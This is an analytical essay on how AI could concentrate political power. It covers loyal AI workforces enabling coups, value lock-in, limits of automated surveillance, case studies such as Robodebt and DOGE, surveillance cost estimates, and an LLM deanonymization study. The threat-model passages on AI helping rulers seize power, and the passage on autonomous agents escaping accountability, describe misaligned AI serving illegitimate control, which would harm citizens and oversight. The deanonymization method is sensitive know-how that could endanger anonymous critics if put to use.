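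Davidson and colleagues describe how this might happen. In one scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will give priority to his directives, with minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it. In another, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to deploy robots whose developers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state but have not specified which to follow when the two conflict.

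A president could demand loyal AI without planning a coup. He might want to improve public services or remove officials who keep obstructing the policies he campaigned on. The report makes no claim about how many leaders would seize power if they could, but it suggests that many might do so only if an easy opportunity arose. A loyal AI workforce requested for some other reason could give them that opportunity years later.

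Leaders might also have a plausible legal argument. Davidson says in the interview that nobody has expected drones to check whether their orders are legal, and that a president could argue that robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, which limits presidential control over the army. But the framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he is not confident that the text rules out a robot army loyal to the president.

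Even developers who wanted AI to obey the law would have to decide what it should do when authorities disagree. At Bornholmer Strasse, an AI guard might have raised the barrier at seven o'clock because a Politburo member had said on television that people could leave, or kept it down all night because the colonel had told it to. Either decision could count as following legitimate orders.

Some leaders may not want loyal AI, because their successors would inherit it. Davidson and colleagues mention two cases in which American politicians accepted limits on their own power. George Washington chose not to seek a third term, and the Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, although a simple majority could abolish it. These cases give some hope that leaders who expect to leave office will accept such limits, but much less hope that a leader who intends to stay will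 do so.

80,000 Hours suggests that power might also remain spread out because, if competition between AI companies stays strong, ordinary people may get AI systems nearly as capable as the government's. An opposition party could then use AI to spot a pattern in the tax audits or prepare 5,000 appeals. This would help a good deal while courts and elections still worked, but much less if the president also controlled robots that could clear the streets.

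### How a ruler could discard his supporters

Dictators today have to keep some people happy. A general who helped the ruler take power could help someone else replace the ruler, so the ruler gives the general money, promotions or influence over policy. Davidson adds that leaders who are dismantling a democracy need an ideology or other justification that their supporters can accept, which limits how openly they can grab power.

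Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. A leader might need human allies to seize power, but could then replace them all, even the closest, with loyal AI systems.

Suppose a president relies on the head of the tax agency, the interior minister and the army chief. He automates the tax agency first, so its head can no longer threaten to stop the audits. The interior minister doesn't object, because the audits mostly hurt his rivals. The president then gives police surveillance to AI staff, and the minister loses his power too. By the time the president starts replacing soldiers with robots, the army chief has no powerful allies left, and the AI staff's surveillance records show whom he has been calling.

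The allies would be safer if they all refused to let the president automate the first agency. Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will see this and keep each other in check. But each change weakens only one of them, and the first to object might lose his job immediately. The others might wrongly believe that the president would never do the same to them.

Ordinary people would lose influence as well. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one after dissatisfaction spread through society. The military could not run the country well without civilians' cooperation. A ruler with enough AI workers could replace people who went on strike.

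A ruler with AI might also depend less on his citizens' money. Political scientists speak of a "resource curse" in countries where the government gets its revenue from oil or minerals instead of from taxing citizens, and so has less reason to answer to them. Davidson and colleagues think a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies could also become less accountable to its citizens.

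None of this requires mass violence. Davidson imagines that a president with a robot army would probably send protesters home without shooting them, because he would still benefit from looking legitimate. He could then ignore one court ruling after another as people realised that nobody could stop him.

### How such rule could last

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the report on coups, had earlier written *AGI and Lock-in* with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values or institutions almost indefinitely.

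Dictatorships often change when the ruler dies or his officials stop believing in the cause. AI could prevent much of this. A ruler could leave a detailed digital record of his aims, with copies in many places so that errors in one could be corrected from the others. AI systems would consult the record in new situations. If later versions of these systems began to interpret it differently, earlier versions could detect the change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years if most of the world's powers set it up and enabled it to defend itself.

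They argue that this would be possible, not that it is likely. It would require AI systems that reliably pursued the ruler's aims, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that. Solving alignment would keep an AI from replacing the ruler it had helped into power, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a permanent human dictatorship.

Foreign governments might still be able to remove a dictator who controlled only one state, though Davidson and colleagues warn that these governments could sign treaties promising not to interfere and use AI to make the treaties permanent. The danger would be greatest in the country that leads in AI, which Davidson and colleagues took to be the United States in 2025 and possibly China later. Very rapid AI progress might let that country dominate all others, and its ruler would then be free of the foreign creditors and allies that East Germany's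 leaders had to worry about in 1989.

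## The case that automated control stays error-prone and in human hands

Sceptics doubt that any AI system can reliably search a whole population, whether for a dictator's opponents or for the terrorists a democratic government wants to stop. They also expect people to go on deciding what the system looks for and what happens to anyone it flags. If they are right, AI will disappoint both dictators who hope to rely on it to stay in power and people who hope it will be an impartial guardian.

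These are separate claims. A system that makes many mistakes could still keep a ruler in power, and human control could mean control by very few people.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give the fullest argument that the mistakes will continue. Any system that estimates how risky people are needs a threshold, the score above which the authorities act. Suppose the police in a Chinese city score residents on how likely they are to organise a protest. A teacher who has bought forty sheets of card and exchanged messages with a dismissed factory worker scores 70. If the threshold is 60, officers visit her, even though she may only be planning an art lesson. If it is 80, they leave her alone and could miss a march she is planning.

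If the police lower the threshold for flagging people, they catch more of the regime's real opponents but also harass more innocent people, who may turn against the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They think it is a feature of prediction that better engineering cannot remove.

The choice between letting the software act on its own and having officials verify every alert is harder at a large scale. Without verification, even a small error rate affects thousands of people. Verifying every alert creates a backlog, and the government loses much of the speed it bought the software for.

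Rulers may respond with what Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash", repeatedly tightening controls at politically sensitive times and then abruptly loosening them when the public gets angry. Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. Health-code apps gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. Errors sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In November 2022 protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December Beijing announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, and the authorities then detained or pressured some of the protesters.

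This sequence fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The government was also under economic strain, and long lockdowns would have angered people even if every code had been correct.

### Ninety-nine threats and ten thousand innocent people

The best part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose a government scans a million people, of whom one in 10,000 is a real threat. That makes 100 threats and 999,900 other people. Suppose also that the software is 99 percent accurate, meaning that it flags 99 percent of the threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It will flag:

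- 0.99 × 100 = 99 real threats;
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 people who are not threats.

The police now have a list of 10,098 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to a real threat. If 100 investigators each checked one person a week, they would need almost two years to finish.

A vendor may truthfully advertise "99 percent accuracy" for a system that is nearly useless, because accuracy on its own means very little when threats are rare. If one person in 10,000 is a threat, a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99 percent of the population.

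Anastasopoulos and Lian go further and claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true only if the error rate stays the same. Suppose a better system still catches 99 percent of the threats but wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of everyone else. The number of false alarms falls to about 100:

0.0001 × 999,900 ≈ 100

The list now has about 199 names, and half of them are real threats. The same investigators could check everyone in two weeks.

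Elsewhere in their article, Anastasopoulos and Lian use a different example, with only ten threats in a million people. The results for both examples are:

| Threats per million people | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Real threats flagged | False alarms | Share of the list who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | about 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
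| 10 | 0.01% | about 10 | 100 | 9% |

More generally, if *p* is the share of the population who are threats, *s* the share of threats that the system catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, then the share of flagged people who are threats is:

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a system catches nearly all the threats and its false-positive rate equals the share of threats in the population, about half the people it flags are actual threats. The rarer threats are, the lower the false-positive rate has to be to keep the list that accurate.

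Better AI can therefore help a ruler a great deal. As long as the system makes any mistakes, somebody still has to choose between missing opponents and harassing innocent people, but that choice is much easier when the ruler has to investigate 100 innocent people rather than 10,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", though a dictator could manage with one that is good but imperfect.

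### Could a system get that good?

Checking everyone on the list again can reduce false alarms. If a second system also wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people, and its errors were independent of the first system's, only 0.01 percent of innocent people would fail both checks, the same rate as in the better example. But the second check would miss one more real threat.

But two systems that use the same information will tend to make the same mistakes. The teacher's forty sheets of card and her messages to the factory worker would mislead both. The second check would need new information, such as her lesson plans. Human investigators can gather this, but they are slow. AI agents might do it for thousands of people at once, if processing is cheap enough and they can get the records.

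The lowest achievable error rate also depends on the task. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm someone's identity when the state already has a suspect and a photograph, but they think it is much less reliable at picking out future troublemakers from millions of people whom the police do not already suspect. Whether a face belongs to the person in a photograph is already settled, but whether the teacher will join a march next month may depend on things that have not happened yet, which more data about her could not reveal.

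A government would also struggle to find out how well its system worked. To tell a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent from one of 0.1 percent, testers would need about 10,000 people they knew were innocent. The first rate would produce about one false alarm among them and the second about ten. In a democracy, trials and appeals give some independent, though far from perfect, evidence of who was innocent. Under a regime that extracts confessions, an interrogator can turn a false alarm into a recorded success, and engineers who train the next version on those records will teach it to repeat the mistake.

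Some rulers may tolerate false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that these errors use up police time and lead citizens to conclude that obedience will not keep them safe. Both problems are smaller if a flag only triggers closer monitoring by software, which the person flagged may never notice. A regime can also accept public anger and rely on force. In Iran, the authorities installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who violated the dress code. Women kept defying it, and the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining the protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived those protests through extreme violence rather than technology.

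### Why frightened people make poor training data

Censorship software learns to recognise dissent from examples, and people who fear punishment supply few of them. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The more a government represses its citizens, the less their words reveal about what they think, and the worse AI performs when trained on those words.

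In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell, who had made a similar argument himself, describes how Yang tested the idea. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive material. The model became less accurate at censorship where there had already been more censorship and repression. Governments most need such a model to work during crises, but an abstract of the study in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) adds that accuracy fell further at those times, when people say what they really think.

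More posts from Weibo hardly helped, but text from Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write about the same subjects without censorship, did. One of Farrell's readers compared this to an old joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets leave Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), an article that uses the phrase more broadly, warns that censorship and propaganda can also influence AI systems that developers in democracies train.

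It is less clear how far foreign data solves the dictator's problem. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, notes that the puns and code words people use on Chinese platforms differ from what they write on Western ones. He cites simulations in which extra data did not make up for the bias. Both accounts can be true if uncensored text noticeably improves the software but still leaves it worse than it would be in a freer country. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, takes the problem seriously enough to suggest that Chinese dissidents on Western platforms write plainly, so that the government can't collect their code words and train its software on them.

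He also gives an example of how such a system behaves. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. The authorities were a little late to censor this new subject, which Chinese social media users had already discussed in large numbers, but the censorship then reached into private messages. When one man sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, the message stayed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

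Law says companies still need human censors because of gaps like this. AI does the first scan, and people decide ambiguous cases. He describes a similar arrangement in leaked material about the surveillance technology that China exports. Software flags suspicious users or internet traffic, and analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

Officials' incentives also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a local official whose superiors demand stability has a reason to suppress alerts, while one whose superiors demand vigilance has a reason to inflate them. Companies that sell the software may exaggerate its reliability. Automating the analysis does not remove these incentives, and it may hide the problem, because a false number looks more authoritative on a dashboard than in a local party secretary's letter.

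The first of two good replies to the data problem is that a regime may not need to know what its people think. Another of Farrell's readers noted that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 and has got by with reports from local officials and informants. The commenter attributed its survival more to a loyal elite and close ties between the party and the army. Poor information might cause an occasional bad surprise without bringing down the government.

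The second reply is that AI has changed since Yang ran his experiment. General language models are trained on text from many countries, including a lot of uncensored Chinese text, and can often infer what a new euphemism means from context. They should therefore recognise disguised criticism better than software trained mainly on censored posts. But they can't recover an opinion that someone has never expressed. A model might learn what a protester's blank sheet of paper means within hours, but that would still be too late to predict who would hold one up.

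### Facial recognition and protest in China

If false alarms and bad data crippled automated control, cities that bought more of it should have had just as many protests as those that bought less. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *AI-tocracy* with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database that draws on news articles. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts for any with companies making facial-recognition AI. About 28,000 of the contracts with these companies were for public security. One, for a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

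A one-standard-deviation rise in an area's unrest (standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies) led local security agencies to increase their purchases of facial-recognition AI by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Cities buy this technology because they have had protests and expect more, so a simple comparison might make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When people are protesting somewhere in China, the weather in other places, such as thunder or rain, helps predict whether people there will protest too. The police can't control the weather, so the researchers could test whether protest-friendly weather leads to fewer protests where the police already have more AI.

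An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference. Neither did facial-recognition AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result isn't just due to richer or better-run cities buying more technology.

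The figure of a quarter is not very certain. In the basic analysis, it is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level, though the evidence is stronger after accounting for differences in population. Purchases of police AI, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance, so cities with more of it may have differed in some other way that the study missed. Censors might also have kept some protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally do not target reports of local unrest, and that the study found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

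Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that the technology is accurate, because the study counts protests and doesn't count the innocent people whom the police questioned. Officers who visited everyone whose face resembled a protester's might make many mistakes and still frighten people into staying at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian partly accept this. They say people censor themselves because they might be watched, so a regime benefits from exaggerating what its machines can do. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. They expect the bluff to fail once people see enough errors.

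*AI-tocracy* can't settle whether AI could stop a nationwide movement. Its data end in 2020, before the blank-paper protests, and the average reduction in local unrest it reports is little evidence either way. Facial recognition is also the kind of task for which Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is useful. The two works disagree more about how much a government can achieve with the software than about what the software can do.

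The findings about staff may matter more to the wider argument. A year after police departments bought facial-recognition AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is modest evidence that rulers can keep control with fewer people on the street, even with imperfect technology.

A government that buys a mediocre system may also help to pay for a better one. Companies were producing almost 50 percent more software, including products for ordinary customers, within two years of their first contract with a security agency after local unrest. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues claim that AI contributes to China's stability, not that this stability depends mainly on AI.

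### Who gained power when governments automated

The sceptics' second claim is that people stay in charge. Four governments that automated some of their decisions, or said they would, provide a rough test of that claim.

In April 2022 several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped letting customers withdraw cash. Hundreds of depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their savings, and their health codes turned red. The news site Sixth Tone reported that this happened to 1,317 depositors, only 446 of whom were in the city.

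According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, two officials at the city's epidemic control centre, decided to give the 1,317 people red codes. Software had not mistaken them for Covid patients. The two officials told two others and a manager at a data company to carry out the decision, so five people could restrict the movements of 1,317, most of whom were outside the city. Without the codes, they would have needed police officers at many stations and on many roads, and some of those officers might have questioned the order.

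The local disciplinary authorities punished all five. They said Feng and Zhang had acted "without authorization", removed Feng from his position and demoted Zhang. Global Times' *Changing people's health codes for reasons other than epidemic control forbidden* (2022) reported that a national health official said local governments must never change codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. But depositors' codes were turning red again in July.

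Australia's Robodebt program used simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used it to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the program divided each person's annual income from tax data by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, it raised a debt.

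Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in six months, loses her job, and claims benefits for the rest of the year. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. The program divides her earnings by the 26 fortnights in the year, treats her as though she had earned 1,000 dollars in each, and wrongly bills her. A faster computer would make the same error sooner, because the fault is in the averaging.

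The Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* says that the notices went out without human oversight and puts their total value at more than 1.7 billion dollars. The scheme's method, income averaging, also conflicted with social security law. Some recipients appealed and won, but the department could keep using the method on everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging.

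Police usually lose time to mistakes, but Robodebt's mistakes brought in money, so the government had less reason to look for them. It had planned to apply the scheme to more than 850,000 cases and collect over a billion dollars. Instead, after a federal court found the scheme unlawful, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. A later government set up a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses ministers in the previous government of ignoring warnings for years, including some from public servants. The accusation comes from their political opponents, but the tribunal decisions show that warnings existed.

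In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website. He said Diella would take over public tenders and rid them of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, so this was not AI rule. The announcement left it unclear who would check Diella's decisions.

AKSHI, the state agency for information technology, had developed the assistant Diella. In December 2025 AKSHI's director and her deputy were under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. Neither had been convicted, and the accusations did not concern decisions by Diella. Still, Rama's promise depended on the people who maintained the software.

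The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk unofficially led in the first months of President Donald Trump's second term, promised to cut waste in the American government. *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes DOGE's plan to have a language model analyse federal employees' weekly reports and help decide who would keep their jobs. It also cites staff at the national public health agency who said that DOGE had completely disregarded a list of essential employees that people had checked. DOGE gained access to personal data from several agencies, including information that officials had previously kept separate.

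DOGE also planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security in September 2025, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote that DOGE had produced few successful examples of automation. They argued that the tool could not be neutral because its users had already decided they wanted fewer rules. Meanwhile, the administration had dismissed independent inspectors, and for months it was unclear who was in charge of DOGE.

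Salvaggio thinks AI served mainly as an excuse. When House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Musk's algorithms were finding enormous amounts of fraud, no particular official had to defend calling a payment fraudulent. DOGE's published savings listed an $8 million contract as $8 billion. Schneier, Sanders and Salvaggio are critics writing opinion pieces, so their essays are better evidence of DOGE's aims than of how much its software decided.

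| Case | Who set the rule | Who could override it | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henan | Two city officials, in place of the official epidemic rules | The same officials, and authorities above them | Depositors could complain but had no workable appeal |
| Robodebt | The Department of Human Services, under its ministers | Ministers and, in the end, the courts | Recipients, one debt at a time, and later through a class action |
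| Diella | The prime minister's government and its technology agency | The prime minister | Unclear from the announcement |
| DOGE | DOGE and the Trump administration | The president, and courts or Congress within their powers | People who could persuade a court that they faced real harm |

Having to prove more than a risk of harm was a serious obstacle for the people who sued over DOGE's access to Treasury data. A federal judge refused to block the access because they had shown only a risk. Outsiders who can't see how officials use a database may find it hard to prove more than that until the damage is done.

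In all four cases, people held final authority, as the sceptics predict and as Sania and colleagues found in their six systems. That is little comfort to anyone worried about concentrated power, because even these crude systems reduced the number of people who had to agree. The two officials in Zhengzhou needed only three helpers. Robodebt let a department accuse half a million people without needing a caseworker to believe any of the accusations. If DOGE's plans had worked, a small group's judgement would have replaced that of officials across the government.

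These four cases can't show how often this happens, because most of them became famous only after something went wrong. They do suggest that errors are easier to undo where victims can reach an independent court. Australians got their money back, though it took years. In Henan, the authorities punished the officials, but the red codes returned.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) rejects the idea that people will stay in charge, arguing that autonomous AI is becoming a power that neither democracies nor dictatorships can hold to account. He points to AI agents that run on decentralised networks and can manage their own money and computing resources. Law works by setting out what people ought to do and punishing them if they don't, and he thinks neither step works on such a system. His article is an argument in legal theory and gives no example of a government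 that tried to stop its own AI and failed. The software in Henan and Australia was much simpler than the agents he has in mind. Officials in Zhengzhou could turn a code green again whenever they liked, and the Australian government could have stopped Robodebt at any time in the four years it let the scheme run.

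## Does AI make surveillance cheaper?

Robodebt was cheap to run partly because no caseworker checked the debts before the notices went out. Wages have always been a large part of the cost of surveillance, so a ruler who replaced officials with AI might save money and also need fewer people to cooperate.

Researchers disagree about how much it can save. Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of watching people on a large scale. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies China, told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that high technology costs money instead of saving it, because somebody has to maintain it. They are partly talking about different costs:

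- Collection means getting the data, for example by following a suspect or installing a camera.
- Reading means working out what the data show.
- Review means checking whether an alert is right.
- Enforcement means acting on it, with anything from a fine to an arrest.

Older technology had already made it cheap to collect much of the information used in surveillance. AI mainly makes it cheaper to read that information, and its effect on the cost of review and enforcement depends on what the government wants to do.

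### What it costs to use people

East Germany is the usual benchmark for surveillance by people. BStU, the archive of the Stasi's records, counts 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives a population of 16 million, so about 0.6 percent of East Germans worked for the Stasi full-time and another 1.2 percent informed for it, or one person in 57 altogether. Earlier estimates put the number of informants at 174,000, so that count is uncertain.

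The United States has about 340 million people, so a Stasi of the same relative size there would need roughly 1.9 million full-time staff and 4 million informants. If each employee cost as much as an FBI agent, about $131,000 a year in 2013, the staff alone would cost around $250 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the Stasi also employed guards and clerks, who would cost less, but it shows roughly how much a government would be trying to save.

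The figure for an FBI agent, about $50 an hour, comes from *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014), which compares ways of tracking one suspect. Following someone without being noticed or losing them might take five agents in five cars, at a total cost of $275 an hour including the running of the cars. A GPS device needs four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, plus a service fee of $40 a month.

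| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in a car, following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the suspect's phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Tracking a suspect by GPS was 770 times cheaper than using five cars because nobody had to follow the suspect, and it didn't need AI. The beeper saved much less because two agents still had to drive behind the suspect.

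These figures cover only the cost of collecting data. Bankston and Soltani left out the price of the equipment, the time agents spend reviewing the data, and the cost of using it in an investigation. Tracking a thousand cars by GPS would cost $240,000 a month, before paying anyone to review the thousand maps.

Bankston and Soltani were responding to a Supreme Court case, *United States v. Jones*, in which police tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones. Police rarely followed anyone for a month because it took too many officers. Bankston and Soltani proposed that the law replace such practical protections when technology removes them. Under their rule of thumb, a technique that makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, so the constitutional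 limits on searches should apply. They admit that ten is somewhat arbitrary.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective conducting surveillance reports where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one who spies on them reports what they said. Computers have long been good at surveillance, but spying used to require a person to listen to the conversation or read the letters. Schneier expects AI to make it possible to spy on whole populations.

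### Reading every camera in America

In March 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the American Dwarkesh Podcast, estimated the cost of having AI watch every security camera in the United States. His essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, responded to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. He points out that the US Constitution does not protect data people share with their bank, phone company or email provider, and that the government may buy such data in bulk without a warrant. In his view, agencies have lacked only the staff to go through it.

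Patel assumes that there are 100 million cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for what a model reads and writes. He uses a price of ten cents per million tokens, which he says is enough for a fairly good open-source model that can interpret images. The calculation is:

- 8,640 frames per camera per day × 1,000 tokens × 365 days = 3.15 billion tokens per camera per year;
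- 3,150 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $315 per camera per year;
- $315 × 100 million cameras = $31.5 billion per year.

That is about an eighth of the wage bill for an American Stasi. China has more than 600 million cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). At the same price, they would cost about $190 billion a year.

The estimate leaves out several costs. The model has to produce text describing each frame, and companies usually charge more for output than for input. If it produced 100 tokens per frame at four times the input price, the total would rise to $44 billion. The cameras would also have to send their images to the model, which at 100 kilobytes per image would come to about 86 million gigabytes a day. Many cameras belong to shops, landlords and homeowners, so the government would have to buy access, demand it by law or break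 in.

A still image every ten seconds also shows less than a watching officer would see, because two people can exchange an envelope between images. A description such as "man in blue coat enters pharmacy" does not identify the man or link him to images of him on the next street, so the government would need more software and data to follow him.

Following up on alerts could cost more than everything else. If the system raised one alert per camera per week, or one in about 60,000 frames, it would produce 5.2 billion alerts a year. If an officer spent 15 minutes on each, at the FBI's $50 an hour, review would take the full-time work of 500,000 people and cost $65 billion, more than twice the cost of running the model.

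But the estimate is also too high in one respect. A camera in an empty car park produces thousands of nearly identical images every night, and simple software could discard them. If it discarded nine frames in ten, the model would cost about $3.2 billion a year even if prices never fell. A government looking for protesters could also start with the 1 percent of cameras nearest to squares and public buildings, which would cost $315 million at Patel's full rate.

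Patel's figure is best read as the cost of a first look at the images. Even at $44 billion, a rich government could afford it. Human staff could not have looked at that many images, because with one person per ten screens, ten million people would have to be on shift at any moment.

### How fast is the price falling?

Patel adds that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, his estimated cost of surveillance would fall to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two, and by 2030 it might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House.

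There is good evidence that AI prices have fallen quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked the lowest price of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The steepest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure they would last. A later Epoch AI review dates the drop to between April 2023 and March 2025, a period that ended a year before Patel wrote.

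In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI performance in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to more efficient algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. Patel's tenfold figure is at the top of their range and near the bottom of Epoch's.

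Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a much slower decline. The price per token of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, which means it fell by a factor of 1.9 a year. For mid-range models, halving took 1.55 years. The estimates differ partly because Du follows prices within a class of models, and a cheap model in 2026 can do more than a cheap model in 2023. Epoch and Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of getting the same result over time.

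The same-result measure suits cameras better. If a model can already tell that a man has entered a pharmacy, next year's cheaper model only has to do that equally well. But security agencies may want better results. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most advanced models were becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, because they were bigger and did more reasoning. An agency that always used the most advanced models could end up paying more.

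The price per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. If next year's model costs half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens while it reasons, the job costs 50 percent more. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it writes on a fixed set of tests. Its central estimate was that this price, adjusted for quality, had risen since April 2025. But the margin of error ran from a clear fall to a rise more than four times as large as the central estimate, so the data can't show whether the price rose or fell.

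The main reason is poor data on token use. Two-thirds of the observations pair a price from one month with a token count measured later. The per-task data also include only 14 of the 87 models that earlier studies treated as the cheapest for their level, so *The Price of Intelligence* could not test the decline those studies reported. The paper gives good reason to distrust precise forecasts but doesn't show that AI has stopped getting cheaper.

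The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to Patel's forecast:

| Yearly fall in price | Source | Bill after one year | Bill after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | Epoch AI, for GPT-4's level in science | $790 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 times | Patel, and the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range | $3.2 billion | $32 million |
| 5 times | The bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range | $6.3 billion | $250 million |
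| 1.9 times | Du, for the cheapest class of models | $17 billion | $4.8 billion |

None of these price studies measured the cost of watching video, which may not follow the trend in the price of answering science questions. But even at the slowest rate of decline in the table, the bill would fall below $5 billion in three years.

By then, the price of the model might hardly matter. If cleaning and repairing each camera cost $50 a year, upkeep for 100 million cameras would come to $5 billion. After two years at Patel's rate, the model would account for only about 6 percent of the combined cost. The rest would go to upkeep expenses such as ladders, cables and wages, which cheaper tokens wouldn't reduce.

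### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Critics of a government often write under false names online. An investigator could sometimes identify them from small details, such as a remark about an old job or a local football club, but this took hours. Most people were safe because nobody thought they were worth the effort.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) could identify people from their anonymous posts. They could not check answers about truly anonymous people, so they started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. Then an AI agent with web search tried to identify the person.

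The AI agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67 percent). It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. An FBI agent at $50 an hour would have to make an identification in about seven minutes to match the higher figure. Even if a human needed one hour per profile, the saving would exceed the tenfold threshold that Bankston and Soltani proposed for location tracking.

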